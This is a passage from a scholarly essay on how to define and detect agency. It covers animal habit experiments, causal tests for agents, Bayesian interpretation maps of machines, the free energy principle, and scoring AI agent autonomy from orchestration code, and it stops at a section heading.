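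The same action can change from goal-directed to habitual, and back. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when rats press freely for long periods. When rats could earn food only during 30-second tones, and only during half of those tones, they were still sensitive to devaluation after about 1,054 rewarded presses. When every tone brought food, a habit developed. A change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a habitual action goal-directed again. The test therefore classifies an animal's action under particular conditions rather than the animal itself.

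*Predictive representations* (2024) describes a theory that connects the two kinds of action with two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-based system predicts what an action will produce and checks what that outcome is worth now. A model-free system stores only how much reward the action has brought in the past, and this number stays the same when the rat falls ill elsewhere. A behavioural test can distinguish these two systems, but it cannot establish the computation by itself, because a lookup table with an entry for "the food has become bad" would also pass.

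Failing the test is ambiguous too. In earlier experiments with people, researchers let participants eat one food until they were full, and took continued key presses for that food as a sign of habit. But some participants might have wanted the food for later. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, used money instead, so that earning the devalued reward meant a loss. They trained 107 students for one day or three. Most behaved in a goal-directed way after either length of training. Habit-like pressing was more common among those for whom the devaluation had worked less well, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. The team found the same link when they reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies. A system may therefore fail to adapt because the outcome still has value for it, or because it hasn't detected the change.

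### Ordinary variables and mechanism variables

Kenton and colleagues turn the idea behind these experiments into a general definition of an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. They make this precise by adding a second layer of variables to a causal model.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but it cannot see where the cheese is before it moves. $D$ is the mouse's choice, $X$ is the square it reaches, and $U$ is whether it gets the cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left.

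The ordinary variables $D$, $X$ and $U$ take new values each time the mouse runs. Each has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, that determines how it depends on the variables before it. $\tilde X$ is the value of $p$, $\tilde U$ is the value of $q$, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule.

If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

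$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30. Changing either mechanism reverses the order, and changing both restores it.

| Moves as intended ($p$) | Cheese on the right ($q$) | Right succeeds | Left succeeds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
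| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

The advantage of going right is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, so the best choice reverses whenever $p$ or $q$ alone crosses one half. If either equals one half, the mouse has no reason to prefer a side.

The mouse can respond to such a change only if it can learn about it. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine repeating the experiment many times with the same mouse. A change to a mechanism lasts through all the runs, so the mouse can adjust its rule using the results of earlier runs, and the experimenters wait until its choices settle before recording them. A change to an ordinary variable, such as carrying the mouse to the left once, affects a single run and comes too late for the mouse to adapt.

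If the mouse starts going left after the cheese moves, the model gains an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. If the mouse changes sides when the ice changes, the model gains an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. The ordinary arrows run forwards, from choice to position to cheese. The new arrows run back from the consequences to the rule behind the choice, and they formally represent doing something for a reason.

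### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

The backward arrows do not yet show whether the mouse wants cheese or merely likes being on the right. Kenton and colleagues separate the two with what they call terminal edges. An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is terminal if it passes two checks:

1. The system still responds to a change in $\tilde W$ after the experimenters stop $W$ from affecting anything further along.
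2. The system no longer responds once they stop $V$ from affecting anything.

The arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ passes both checks. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut off. If the experimenters make the mouse's position independent of its choice, its choice no longer affects whether it eats, so it has no reason to adapt. The arrow from $\tilde X$ fails the first check because the mouse wants a position only as a means to getting cheese, which it wants for its own sake. If the chance of getting cheese is the same in every square, the mouse stops caring how slippery the floor is.

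Algorithm 1 finds the arrows by testing every ordered pair of variables, which makes 30 pairs for the mouse's six variables. For each pair, it holds all other variables fixed, varies the first, and checks whether the second changes. It then applies the two checks to the arrows between mechanisms. Algorithm 2 uses the resulting diagram to identify agents. Wherever a terminal edge runs from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$, it labels $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility, and it assigns connected decisions and utilities to the same agent. Algorithm 3 does the reverse, deriving the arrows between mechanisms from a diagram of decisions and utilities.

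These arrows can show influence that an ordinary diagram omits. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, and other researchers had earlier proposed that a recommender system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its user rather than actual clicks. This was supposed to remove any incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers commonly fit such models to past clicks. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the model would make different predictions, and the recommender's policy would change too. If the proposal is read as using a model fitted this way, the system does influence opinions in a goal-directed way.

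### What the theorems assume

Theorem 1 states that Algorithms 1 and 2 recover the true decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, with at least one of each. A link means that a decision can affect a utility.
- Whatever the mechanisms are, each agent makes the best choice for its utilities in every situation, given what the other agents do.
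- An agent that has several equally good rules always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
- Experimenters can make any variable depend on its inputs in any deterministic way they like.

Algorithm 2 undoes Algorithm 3 (Theorem 2). Algorithm 3 also undoes Algorithm 2 if every mechanism with an incoming arrow from another mechanism has at least one incoming terminal edge (Theorem 3).

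The theorem depends heavily on the fourth assumption, that only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences, which is close to the definition itself. The theorem therefore shows that the experiments find agents of the kind the definition describes, but not that the definition is correct. The second assumption rules out every real animal that sometimes makes a poor choice. Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions, under which the algorithms still find each decision but may also label other variables as decisions. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* limits the claim to discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Which variables count as decisions and utilities also depends on which variables the modeller includes.

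Kenton and colleagues themselves give cases that break the first assumption. When a robot helps a person and shares their utility, Algorithm 2 labels the two a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose actions affect its utility only through other agents' expectations. For example, a parent might give a child a sweet whenever the child tidies a room. The rule makes the room tidier because the child responds to it, though no single sweet has that effect. Algorithm 2 would treat whether the parent gives a sweet as a chance event.

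In the discussion of the post announcing Kenton and colleagues' paper, a co-author wrote that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. The co-author thought the paper was mainly useful for clarifying concepts, because an experiment that could be run in principle gives the word "agent" a definite meaning.

### The rock, the thermostat and the frozen policy

Under this test, the rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because its size never adapts to the pipe. This result does not depend on how many other sizes an analyst considers possible, whereas the rock's MEG score did. The test also works for a system with only one choice between two options, where compression-based definitions have almost nothing to compress.

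Suppose someone alters a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. When the room is cold, the thermostat still turns the device on, and keeps it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat responds to the temperature but not to a change in how the heater affects it, so by this definition the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

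A neural network trained on the mouse's task is in the same position once its developers freeze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If it has learned to always go right, it will keep going right after the cheese moves and succeed 30% of the time instead of 70%. Retraining would make it go left. The network and its training process together are an agent, but Kenton and colleagues say the trained network alone generally is not.

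A rat with a habit resembles the frozen network during the devaluation test, because it gets no pellets and so can't learn anything new about what pressing leads to. The causal test is more lenient, since the mouse gets as many runs as it needs. Suppose a mouse repeats whichever choice has recently brought the most reward, and sometimes tries the other. It will eventually switch to the left, so it counts as an agent, even though it would fail a devaluation test. Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a similar program, a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards. The method labels the algorithm's choice a decision and its reward a utility. A system can therefore pass the test without predicting consequences before it acts.

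### Is including the creation process an insight or a defect?

Kenton and colleagues stress that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Anyone predicting how a recommender will behave after its developers retrain it on new users should therefore study the training process, because the current network's inability to adapt is weak evidence of how the retrained one will behave.

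In the discussion of the announcement, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it counterintuitive to call a system together with its creation process an agent. Another commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A member of Kenton's team replied that people would have different reflexes if they had evolved under different conditions. On this view, a reflex counts as a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers.

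By that reasoning, nearly everything made or evolved is part of some agent. A manufacturer would have made Filan's bottle cap wider if bottles had wider necks. The rock also qualifies if a mason cut it to fit the pipe. If the creation process counts, the definition separates designed things from accidents but hardly distinguishes among designed things.

A further problem with defining agency from a system's mechanism is that the mechanism alone may not show how the system came to be. Suppose an engineer builds one thermostat and an identical one is assembled by chance. They have the same state-transition table and will behave identically in every future situation, but only the first was created by a process that would have adapted if the heater had been different. A mechanistic description would have to cover the engineer as well as the device to reveal this difference.

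The author who answered the question about reflexes also suggested a category of "proper agents", whose agency is their own and not merely inherited. A human would qualify because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably would not. In an experiment, the difference is whether the heater is altered before the thermostat is built, which tests the designer, or afterward, which tests the thermostat. Both tests are legitimate, but they support different predictions, so anyone who claims that something is an agent should specify which test they are relying on.

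### Adapting within a prompt

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before people use it, but unlike the frozen policy, the model may still adapt. Suppose it plays the mouse's game in a long conversation that records every choice and result. After the cheese moves, the model may start choosing left because its input now contains a run of failures on the right.

The causal definition can accommodate this if each run of the game counts as a new trial. In the bandit example, the policy on the second trial depends on the choice and reward on the first. In the conversation, the text carries the choices and rewards from one trial to the next. A model that changes sides therefore passes the test when considered together with its prompt, even if its training is left out. An analyst could instead treat the whole conversation as one input to a fixed function, in which case nothing has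 adapted. Leventov made a related objection to the assumption that mechanisms stay fixed within a single interaction, since people can change their policy after one event.

That a system follows fixed rules is a poor reason to deny that it is an agent. A slightly better thermostat could record whether the room warms more with the heater on or off, and swap its "on" and "off" instructions if it warms more with the heater off. Its program never changes, yet it adapts to a heater that cools, without help from its designers. An ordinary thermostat lacks a stored record of what its actions do and a rule that uses the record. Someone can look for both in a state-transition table. A few lines of code are enough to adapt in this way, so this test for agency is easy to pass.

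How widely and how well a system adapts is therefore more informative than whether it passes. In a later post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and which changes in its environment and goal it can handle. The improved thermostat handles one change, while a language model can respond to many that its developers never listed. The post also uses Dennett's ranking of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. It places language models at the top, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt. That placement depends on how a model acquires information, and does not show that the model plans. The group also announced a result that adaptation requires a causal model.

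The model may not keep what it learns this way. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes between states that depend on the text in a model's prompt and states that its weights carry. Only the second kind persists in a new conversation with nothing carried over. A model that has learned in one conversation that the cheese is on the left will start the next one without that knowledge, unless the system gives it notes from the first. If the model qualifies as an agent because of what it learns in the prompt, it qualifies only as part of a larger system that includes the prompt.

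The goal may also depend on the prompt. The model may adapt to the cheese's location in opposite ways depending on whether the user asks it to get cheese or avoid it. Training, however, adapts the weights to whatever raises the training score. The causal test could therefore find one utility when researchers change the reward and retrain the model, and a different one when they change the consequences of its actions within a conversation. Evidence about one utility is not necessarily evidence about the other.

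How the model learns of the change also matters. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish states caused by a description from states caused by the outcomes of a machine's own actions. Telling the model that the cheese has moved tests whether it can use a description, while letting it fail repeatedly tests whether it can learn from consequences. They warn that a language model may respond as people do only because its training text describes how people respond. Such a model could still be an agent under the causal definition, which does not depend on why a system adapts. But predictions about it are less reliable, because a model that adapts by continuing a familiar kind of story may not adapt when the situation has no familiar story.

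Devaluation is also easier to control in language models than in rats, because researchers can copy a model exactly. Two copies could do a long task in which their actions earn one kind of point and another kind arrives regardless of what they do. One copy would then read that the first kind had become worthless, and the other would read the same about the second kind. As with the rats, researchers should hide the results of further actions, so that the model has to combine what it knows about its actions with what it has just read. Schulz and Scheuber note that identical copies can act differently on the same input, so researchers would need to compare many runs.

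Existing experiments test parts of this. Arghal and colleagues changed the layout of their grids in ways that kept difficulty constant, but they didn't change what a move does. Swapping the effects of "left" and "right" without warning would be closer to the causal test. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task is also closer than the grid changes, because the experimenter changes the sorting rule without saying so and the player has to infer the new rule from feedback. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), the language model made more errors from sticking to an old rule than errors of other kinds in every version of the task. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a player can't know that the rule has changed until a previously correct answer becomes wrong.

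Slow adaptation is harder to excuse when the system can see the better option. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) uses a modified version of a game in which players fill fishing nets by accepting offers of animals. People playing this game persist with one net long after another has become the better choice. The study ran each model 40 times. GPT-5 chose as well as people did once it switched nets, but it persisted longer than they did and so filled fewer nets on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like people. Neither the people nor GPT-5 would satisfy the theorems' assumption that an agent always makes the best choice, although both eventually switch nets.

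## Can a machine's internal states be read as beliefs and goals?

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a definition that ignores how a machine came about. The causal test, by contrast, can give different results for two identical thermostats if an engineer built one and chance assembled the other. Biehl and Virgo start from a complete description of how the machine changes state, and ask whether an observer can assign beliefs and a goal to those states without contradiction. The beliefs must change with new evidence according to the rules of probability, and the outputs must be the best ones for the goal, given the beliefs. This checks only whether the account is consistent, whereas scoring behaviour against a goal measures how well the goal predicts what a system does.

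### What an interpretation must satisfy

Biehl and Virgo's machine has internal states, inputs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and input. Another rule gives the output for each state. A state-transition table with an extra column for outputs contains all of this.

The observer adds a set of hidden states that the outside world might be in, and a model $\kappa(h', i \mid h, a)$. The model gives the probability that the world moves from hidden state $h$ to $h'$ and sends the machine input $i$ when the machine outputs $a$. The observer also chooses an interpretation map $\psi$, which assigns each machine state $m$ a probability distribution over the hidden states. The observer attributes this distribution to the machine as its belief when it is in state $m$.

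Suppose the machine is in state $m$, outputs $a$, receives input $i$ and moves to state $m'$. For the interpretation to be consistent, the belief assigned to $m'$ must be the one that Bayes' rule gives:

$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{\sum_{h} \kappa(h', i \mid h, a)\,\psi(h \mid m)}{\sum_{h''}\sum_{h} \kappa(h'', i \mid h, a)\,\psi(h \mid m)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the new hidden state together with the input, and the denominator is the probability of the input alone. The equation must hold for every state, every input the model allows, and every next state the machine might enter. The input arrives together with the next hidden state, so the new belief is about the world after it has changed.

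To extend the interpretation from beliefs to goals, Biehl and Virgo use partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In these problems, someone acts repeatedly without seeing the world's state directly and tries to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The machine solves a POMDP if its output in each of its internal states is the best action for the belief assigned to that state. The rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

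A standard way to solve a POMDP is to update a belief at each step and take the best action for that belief. A machine whose states are those beliefs clearly meets both requirements. Biehl and Virgo propose using "agent" for the pair of a machine and a problem it solves, so a machine by itself is not an agent under their definition.

### A one-bit memory

Suppose a machine stores only the last reading from a sensor that reports a hidden bit correctly 80% of the time. The natural interpretation map assigns the machine a belief of 0.8 that the bit matches the stored reading. Whether this interpretation works depends on the observer's model of how the bit behaves.

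In one model, the bit takes a fresh random value at each step, and the sensor reports the new value. Earlier readings are then irrelevant, and 0.8 is always correct. In another model, the bit never changes. Two agreeing readings should then give

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

The machine cannot represent this, because it is in the same state after one reading of 1 as after two. For each model, the table compares the belief that the bit is 1 with the belief the map assigns.

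| Stored reading | New reading | Correct if the bit is new each step | Correct if the bit persists | Assigned by the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

For a persistent bit, the interpretation fails even if we change the numbers in the map. After a reading of 1, the machine enters the same state whatever it stored before, so both earlier states would need to represent the same belief. Any new reading would also have to leave that belief unchanged, which is possible only if the machine is already certain. The only consistent maps therefore make the machine certain of the same bit value in both states, whatever the sensor shows.

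Which beliefs are consistent also depends on when the sensor reports. If it reported the old bit just before a new one replaced it, the reading would carry no information about the new bit, and the only consistent belief would be 0.5 in both states.

Suppose the machine outputs its stored reading and the reward is 1 if the output matches the current bit and 0 otherwise. When the bit is new each step, this output matches with probability 0.8 and the opposite output would match with probability 0.2, so the machine solves this problem. When the bit persists, the machine is still right 80% of the time, but it does not meet Biehl and Virgo's definition because its states do not track what the evidence supports.

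A machine with more memory can handle the persistent bit, but it needs infinitely many states. It counts how many more 1s than 0s it has read. Each extra 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by four, so a count of 1 means a probability of 0.8 and a count of 2 means about 0.94. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), the first paper to make interpretation maps an explicit concept, works through a similar counter for inputs that are right 75% of the time.

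### One machine, many interpretations

The one-bit machine's transition table does not contain the figure 0.8. If the observer models the sensor as right 60% of the time, a belief of 0.6 is just as consistent with the table. If the observer models the sensor as wrong 80% of the time, the machine's stored reading stands for a belief that the bit is probably the opposite, and its outputs are optimal for the goal of naming the wrong bit. The machine could be interpreted as truthful with a good sensor or deceitful with a bad one, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's mouse could be interpreted as loving cheese or hating it. Looking inside the machine cannot show which interpretation is correct, because both fit every transition.

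The definition also allows stranger interpretations. Suppose that in the observer's model, the bit never changes and the sensor is never wrong. The one-bit machine is then interpreted as always certain of its last reading. A change in the reading has probability zero under this model, and Bayes' rule is undefined for such events, so any next state is acceptable. Virgo and colleagues compare this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction, and suggest that stricter definitions are possible.

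Even a machine without outputs can be interpreted as influencing the world. Suppose the one-bit memory is in a sealed box that receives readings and sends nothing out. An observer can still use a model in which the sensor is perfect and the next bit tends to copy whatever the memory now holds. This model satisfies the consistency equation, although the memory has no such influence. Biehl and Virgo accept such cases because they want to allow for false beliefs. A machine that reasons well in one environment should still count as having beliefs when someone moves it to another where those beliefs are wrong. Consistency alone therefore does not show that a machine can influence the world, which agency requires.

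*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that the internal models of control theory, which let a controller counteract regular disturbances, also count as Bayesian interpretations of a limited kind. In these interpretations, the belief changes over time to keep up with the world but never depends on the input. By the same reasoning, an observer can interpret a 24-hour clock as having a belief about the time of day, even though the clock takes no input about the time.

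### Formalising the intentional stance

McGregor, timorl and Virgo set out a related theory in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and supply the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They leave out internal states and describe a system only by how likely each output is after any history of inputs and outputs. They then imagine a "teleo-environment", which sometimes emits a success signal that the system cannot observe. This environment represents the system's beliefs and its goal together. An observer may attribute it to the system if no other behaviour would be more likely to produce at least one success signal there.

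The two papers also give general results about how common such attributions are. Every system has at least one, since an observer can imagine an environment where success is equally likely whatever the system does. A stricter condition requires the system's behaviour to be the only optimal one, so that an observer who knew the goal could predict exactly what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system meets this condition for some environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic behaviour, such as a clock's ticking, they imagine an environment in which any departure from that behaviour makes success impossible. A random behaviour is never the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would do just as well.

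McGregor and colleagues call this in a sense a "no-go theorem", and see it as a challenge to attempts such as *Agents and Devices* to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour. The challenge is real but limited, because *Agents and Devices* can give very little weight in advance to a goal such as "tick exactly like this". The theorem shows that the existence of a suitable goal doesn't prove that a system is an agent, but a method that ranks goals can still be informative. McGregor and colleagues do not yet have such a ranking, and suspect that limits on memory and computation might provide one.

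McGregor and colleagues also show that the beliefs attributed to a system should sometimes change over time in a way that departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. On the first step, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X, and otherwise it enters environment Y. It cannot tell X from Y. Action A brings success in X and action B brings success in Y. An ordinary Bayesian would assign probability 0.9 to X, and a system trying to succeed on the next step would choose A. But a system that needs only one success should choose B, because B is the only action that helps if it has not yet succeeded. It then acts as if it were certain of being in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, because the belief is updated on both the system's observations and the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. An observer can restore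 ordinary Bayesian updating by redescribing the environment so that success never occurs twice.

Limited memory can break this pattern. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver needs to take the second exit from a road but cannot remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning off fails, as does never turning off. The best a driver without memory can do is turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the best action under an updated belief would be to turn off for certain, but the driver still does so only half the time. Behaviour that was optimal for the original problem is therefore not optimal for the updated one.

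Like the behavioural scores, this theory gives no way to tell the lookup table from the search program in the stone game. It also gives no way to distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. McGregor and colleagues say that such distinctions would require an account of how the system processes information. A definition of planning would need such an account too.

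### Approximate beliefs

Strange interpretations pass easily, but sensible ones can fail over tiny errors. For example, if the counter for the persistent bit cannot go above 10, it stays at 10 when another agreeing reading arrives. The odds at 10 are about a million to one, and the new reading should raise them to about four million to one. The interpretation fails because the counter misses this update, even though the update would change the belief by less than one part in a million.

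Noise causes a worse problem. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a finite machine could move from any state to any other on any input, every consistent map gives all its states the same belief. This holds however small the probabilities of those moves are, as long as none is zero. If the one-bit memory has a one-in-a-billion chance of storing the wrong reading, the belief of 0.8 is no longer consistent, even for a bit that is new each step. Real hardware and brains make errors, so the definition applies only to an idealised description that leaves out those errors.

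Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, loosen the definition by replacing probabilities with sets of possibilities and allowing a machine to forget. Their version suits the thermostat whose heater stays as it was in the middle band. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off, and that the sensor reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below and "warm" at 21 or above. The system settles into a loop:

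- on at 19 degrees
- on at 20
- off at 21
- off at 20, and then on at 19 again

An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. If the heater is on and the next reading is "middling", a careful reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 20. The thermostat stays on, which the observer still interprets as "19 or 20". This belief is less precise but not false, and the looser definition permits that loss of information.

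Virgo and colleagues prove that an interpretation of this sort exists for every deterministic machine that can keep itself and its surroundings within some acceptable set of states. But the observer chooses that set, and the interpretation may be trivial. For example, a doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes, however complicated the door's movements. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and say that many systems fall between the two, though they do not yet have a way to measure where.

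Another remedy keeps probabilities but restricts which beliefs a machine can hold. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains how such a machine can choose the best available belief $q$ by minimising a quantity called variational free energy:

$$F(q) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, b) - \log P(i)$$

Here $b$ is the exact Bayesian belief, $P(i)$ is the probability that the machine's model assigned to the input before it arrived, and KL measures the mismatch between $q$ and $b$, which is zero only when $q = b$. The last term is the same for every $q$, so minimising $F$ selects the available belief closest to the exact one.

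This changes the result for the one-bit memory. Suppose its only available beliefs are 0.2 and 0.8, and the bit it reads persists. After two readings of 1, the exact belief is 0.94. The mismatch is 0.11 nats for 0.8 and 1.78 for 0.2, so 0.8 is better. When a new reading disagrees with the stored one, the exact belief is 0.5 and the two options tie. Storing the last reading therefore always minimises free energy, and the machine counts as an approximate reasoner about a persistent bit. The drawback is that the observer now also chooses the set of available beliefs, and every machine passes if that set contains only one belief.

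### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle makes a much broader claim about which physical systems reason in this approximate way. It relies on the idea of a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states that separates a system's inside from its outside statistically. If $\mu$ stands for the internal states, $\eta$ for the external states, and $s$ and $a$ for the sensory and active states of the blanket, then

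$$p(\eta \mid \mu, s, a) = p(\eta \mid s, a)$$

Anyone who knows the exact state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by examining the inside. Pearson (2026) explains in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* that a blanket is necessary but not sufficient for reading the internal states as beliefs about the outside. The long-run probabilities of the system's states must also stay constant, and the average internal state for each blanket state must map smoothly to the average external state for that blanket state.

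Active inference, the account of action that goes with the free energy principle, represents a goal as a probability distribution over observations. Levine's example is a creature whose distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is improbable under that distribution, so the creature puts on a coat. Active inference also includes a term that favours actions likely to bring information. Levine shows that without this term, active inference amounts to ordinary maximisation of expected utility. Its goals are therefore no easier to find in a mechanism than other goals.

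Friston has argued that systems whose parts interact only over short distances should generally have blankets. Pearson tested this on simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete and die. He compared the average concentration of one chemical in a spot's core with that in a ring just outside, and took the flow of two chemicals across the boundary as the blanket. Conditioning on the flow should have removed the statistical dependence between inside and outside, but it raised the dependence from 0.075 to 0.130 nats. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so once the flow is known, the concentration on one side gives more information about the other. Using the concentrations at the boundary as the blanket lowered the dependence only to 0.061 nats. A band of the surroundings about as thick as a spot's radius did act as a blanket, but Pearson notes that any short-range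 field would give the same result, so it is not evidence of inference. He tested only particular boundaries and did not rule out every possible blanket.

*One person's modus ponens* (2022) reports a proof that essentially all systems have Markov blankets, in an appropriate sense, as their number of dimensions grows. A defender of the free energy principle would not want blankets to be rare, but if they are this common, having one cannot distinguish agents from other systems. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which uses blankets in its own theory of agency, denies that having one makes a system alive, autonomous or an agent.

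### Whose beliefs are they?

Critics object that the observer supplies the beliefs and boundaries in these descriptions. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Baltieri (2021) summarises an argument he made with Jelle Bruineberg and others that researchers first used blankets as a tool for statistical inference and then came to treat them as real boundaries between agents and their environments. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both uses involve the same concept in different mathematical settings, and that one can treat the free energy principle as a useful tool without taking it literally. *One person's modus ponens* agrees that the principle is essentially a modelling method. This answers the charge that the principle confuses models with reality, but it means giving up the claim that a blanket shows a system really has beliefs.

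In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) argue that an observer can describe a simple feedback system as performing Bayesian inference even though nothing in the system implements the model. They think interpretation maps clarify how such descriptions relate to a system's dynamics, but they consider the theory mainly descriptive because it assumes a successful regulator without explaining how one arises. This is a fair criticism, though a definition of agency doesn't need to explain how agency arises.

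Researchers who use interpretation maps mostly accept that an observer is essential. McGregor and colleagues consider every set of beliefs that fits the system, including beliefs about a world quite unlike the real one. They contrast this with work on the free energy principle, which tends to look for one privileged set of beliefs related to the system's actual surroundings. Virgo and colleagues write that an observer must choose where the system's boundary lies, what the system is trying to do, and how it does it.

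An interpretation can be tested once an observer has made these choices. For example, if the observer specifies an 80% sensor, a persistent bit and exact Bayesian updating, anyone with the transition table can verify that the one-bit memory does not fit. The table can be used to rule out an interpretation, but not to choose among those that remain. Virgo and colleagues suggest examining every possible choice, scoring the choices numerically, or giving priority to goals that keep a system in existence. The last option would favour an organism that regulates its own body temperature over a thermostat that regulates a room's, but it would also exclude a chess program, because its survival does not depend on winning.

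## Can autonomy be measured from the way a system's states change?

People use "autonomy" to mean three different things. One is that a system's own states determine what it does next. Autonomy in this sense looks easier to find in a mechanism because it seems to be a fact about the system's transitions, whereas an interpretation map needs an observer to supply a goal.

In policy and engineering, autonomy usually means acting without human approval. In a 1995 framework, the computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno reserved the word for agents that generate their own goals from internal motivations. Researchers in artificial life mostly call a system autonomous to the extent that its own states, rather than its surroundings, determine its next state.

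A system can have any one of these without the other two. An automatic door opens without anyone's approval, but its designer chose its purpose, and its sensor alone determines whether it opens. A sprinkler timer can follow its own internal count but have no goals of its own and need the gardener to confirm each watering. A robot with a built-in attraction to brightness could adopt whichever lamp looks brightest as its goal, but move only when its owner approves by pressing a button. It arguably generates its own goals, but anyone who sees its camera image can predict which lamp it will choose without knowing its previous state.

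*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* separates these senses in a similar way. Its list of criteria has separate entries for a system's own goals and for an explicit mandate from someone else, and the paper classifies the thermostat as a "delegated" system.

### Scoring autonomy from code

A program's source code often shows whether it acts without approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) defines autonomy as the ability to carry out decisions without human oversight, and scores it by inspecting the orchestration code, the ordinary software that passes a language model's outputs to tools, other models and the user. Nobody has to run the program, so the method is inexpensive and the program cannot do harm during the test.

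They designed the scheme for AutoGen, a popular framework for building such programs, and gave it five attributes with three levels each.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | conversation only | preset tools | runs any code |
| Environment | limits on internet, memory and computing | container that protects the host machine | full access to internet and host machine |
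| Interaction between agents | fixed sequence | flexible but finite | no set end |
| Human involvement | always asks the user | asks the user when to stop | never asks |
| Monitoring | dashboards or explanations for users | logs | no logs |

Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight reached the highest level for actions, and seven reached it for human involvement. A single program can reach different levels on different attributes. For example, GPT-Academic can run any code, has full access to its host machine and sets no limit on how long its agents interact, but it always consults the user.

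In AutoGen, human involvement depends largely on one setting, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Changing it moves a program from one end of the scale to the other without changing the language model. Autonomy in this sense is therefore more a property of the setup around a model than of the model itself. The first two attributes are even further from self-determination, because they measure how much a program could affect rather than who decides what it does.

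The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was highest for interaction between agents (0.67) and lowest for actions (0.30), because developers can add custom tools that are hard to classify. Human involvement can also be hard to judge. Cihon and colleagues ask whether a program that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. Two of their applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one sub-agent that involves a person and others that do the work without one. But the raters put Dream Team at the highest level and GraphRAG at the lowest, perhaps because a person can be either a fallback or the main source of input. Code inspection also misses behaviour that appears only when a program runs.

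### Three conditions for minimal agency

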